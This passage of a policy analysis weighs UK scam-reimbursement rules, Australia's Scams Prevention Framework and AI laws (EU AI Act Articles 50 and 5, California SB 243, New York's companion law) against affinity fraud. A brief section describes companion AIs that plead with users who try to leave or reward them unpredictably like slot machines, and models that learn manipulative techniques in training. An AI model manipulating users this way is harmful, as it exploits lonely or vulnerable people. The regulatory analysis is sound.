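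The rules covered every firm at once, so there was no comparison group. Frontier Economics relies partly on the finding that fraud fell most at the firms where it had been highest, and these firms also tended to face the biggest new costs. But firms with unusually bad figures one year often improve the next, even when the rules don't change. The interviews are more convincing. One firm that hadn't previously promised to reimburse victims described the requirement as "the main driver behind the investment" in its new controls, which included holding riskier payments. The evaluation didn't measure the effects of warnings, delays and staff calls separately.

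It also provides the least evidence about the scams that most resemble affinity fraud. For a fair comparison, the researchers measured the value of scams reported within six months. UK Finance objects that this leaves out many romance and investment scams, which victims often discover late. UK Finance's figures show investment scam losses rising by 40% in 2025, but it counts cases when firms close them, so many of those scams probably began before the new rules.

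A victim of affinity fraud could easily fail to qualify for reimbursement. The rules cover transfers between British accounts, up to £85,000 per claim, if the victim claims within 13 months. They exclude payments to cryptocurrency exchanges and disputes over the quality or terms of something the customer bought. A bank might at first treat a claim over a fellow parishioner's failed fund as such a dispute. The 13-month deadline is a bigger obstacle. Frontier Economics cites data from a firm that represents victims, showing that people took an average of 18 months to report an investment scam. The typical Ponzi scheme in Deason and colleagues' records lasted about three years, so a member who paid once at the start and believed in the scheme until it collapsed would be too late to claim.

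For victims who do qualify, reimbursement might also make it easier to speak up. Some stay silent because they hope the organiser will pay them back, but a member who could get most of his money from his bank within a week would have much less reason to wait for new victims to join. Nobody has tested this, and it would work only if he knew about the rules.

Australia's Scams Prevention Framework, which became law in February 2025, requires businesses in industries designated by the government to take reasonable steps to prevent, detect, report, disrupt and respond to scams. The government is first targeting banks, telecoms companies and some digital platforms, including social media and messaging services. Victims can seek compensation from a business that failed in its duties, but they have no automatic right to a refund. Although the framework gives victims less certainty than the British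 rules, it extends responsibility to the companies whose services scammers use to talk to them.

### When an honestly labelled AI misuses trust

Most of these laws deal with hidden AI or with scams. They offer less protection against an AI that people know to be AI.

| Law | Main duties | Does it cover a disclosed AI that misuses trust? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Disclose AI and mark AI-generated content | No, but Article 5 of the Act may |
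| California's SB 243 | Notices, suicide procedures, protection of minors | Mostly not |
| New York's companion law | Repeated notices, suicide procedures | Mostly not |
| Australia's Scams Prevention Framework | Reasonable steps against scams | Only if someone uses it in a scam |

A companion that pleads with users when they try to leave can satisfy the disclosure rules in both states if it regularly reminds them that it is AI. An earlier draft of SB 243 would have required operators to stop companions from rewarding users at unpredictable intervals, as slot machines do, but legislators removed that requirement.

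European law goes further. According to the European Commission's guidelines, a system can comply with Article 50 of the AI Act and still be illegal under Article 5. Article 5 bans AI that uses manipulative or deceptive techniques, or exploits people's age, disability, or social or economic situation, if it distorts their behaviour and is likely to cause significant harm. The Act's preamble mentions ethnic and religious minorities as people whose situation can make them vulnerable, and affinity fraud often targets such groups.

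Article 5 applies to a system's effects as well as its operator's aims. But its ban on manipulative techniques covers only "purposefully" manipulative or deceptive ones, so lawyers could dispute whether it applies to a model that learned them in training. It would also be hard to show that one app caused significant harm, since a lonely user may have several reasons for giving up her friends.

None of the four laws in the table clearly covers the parish assistant that mistakenly tells a widow her cousin's fund looks sound. The assistant discloses that it is AI, and nobody is using it in a scam. She might have a claim under the rules on financial advice or negligence, but she would have to work out whether to bring it against the parish, the supplier or the company that trained the model.

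### Who pays, and how good the evidence is

| Protection | Best evidence | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and personhood checks | Prices of bought identities, and reasoning | Platforms, and users who give up some privacy |
| Message filters | Tests on invented conversations | Platforms and AI developers |
| Links between accounts | Investigations of single networks | Platforms and AI developers |
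| Disclosure of AI | Experiments on persuasion, not losses | AI developers |
| Bank warnings and delays | Trends in reported scams | Banks, and honest customers who have to wait |
| Intervention by bank staff | Counts of payments stopped | Banks and police |
| Mandatory reimbursement | A before-and-after evaluation | Banks and other payment firms |

Reimbursement has the best evidence of these measures, because its evaluation measured real losses across a whole market. That evidence is still weaker than the randomised trial of letters to victims of mail scams.

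The benefits of the British rules went to consumers. Frontier Economics estimates that firms paid out about as much in reimbursement as before, because they reimbursed a higher share of a smaller total, but spent another £44 million to £56 million a year on prevention and administration. Subtracting these added costs from the £73 million fall in the value of scams leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million.

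That benefit could disappear if the fraud moved elsewhere. Scams that sent money abroad, which the rules don't cover, grew by £39 million a year between 2023 and 2025. If the rules caused all of that growth, and if scams that take longer to come to light fell as much as the others, the result would be between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million. Frontier Economics still thinks the rules probably did more good than harm, because fraud might otherwise have grown and because victims also suffer in ways that can't be measured in money.

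Banks complain that they pay for fraud that begins elsewhere. In UK Finance's figures for 2025, 66% of cases started online, though these accounted for only 32% of losses. Banks would benefit if platforms shared the cost, but their own record supports the idea. Before 2024, the firms that received stolen money had little financial reason to look for it. Once they had to pay half of the reimbursement, many of them improved their monitoring of incoming payments. A social media company that had to pay a share might likewise do more to detect suspicious activity, such as thirty new accounts on one phone. This would not help with affinity fraud that begins in person, for example at a church, because there is no platform to charge.
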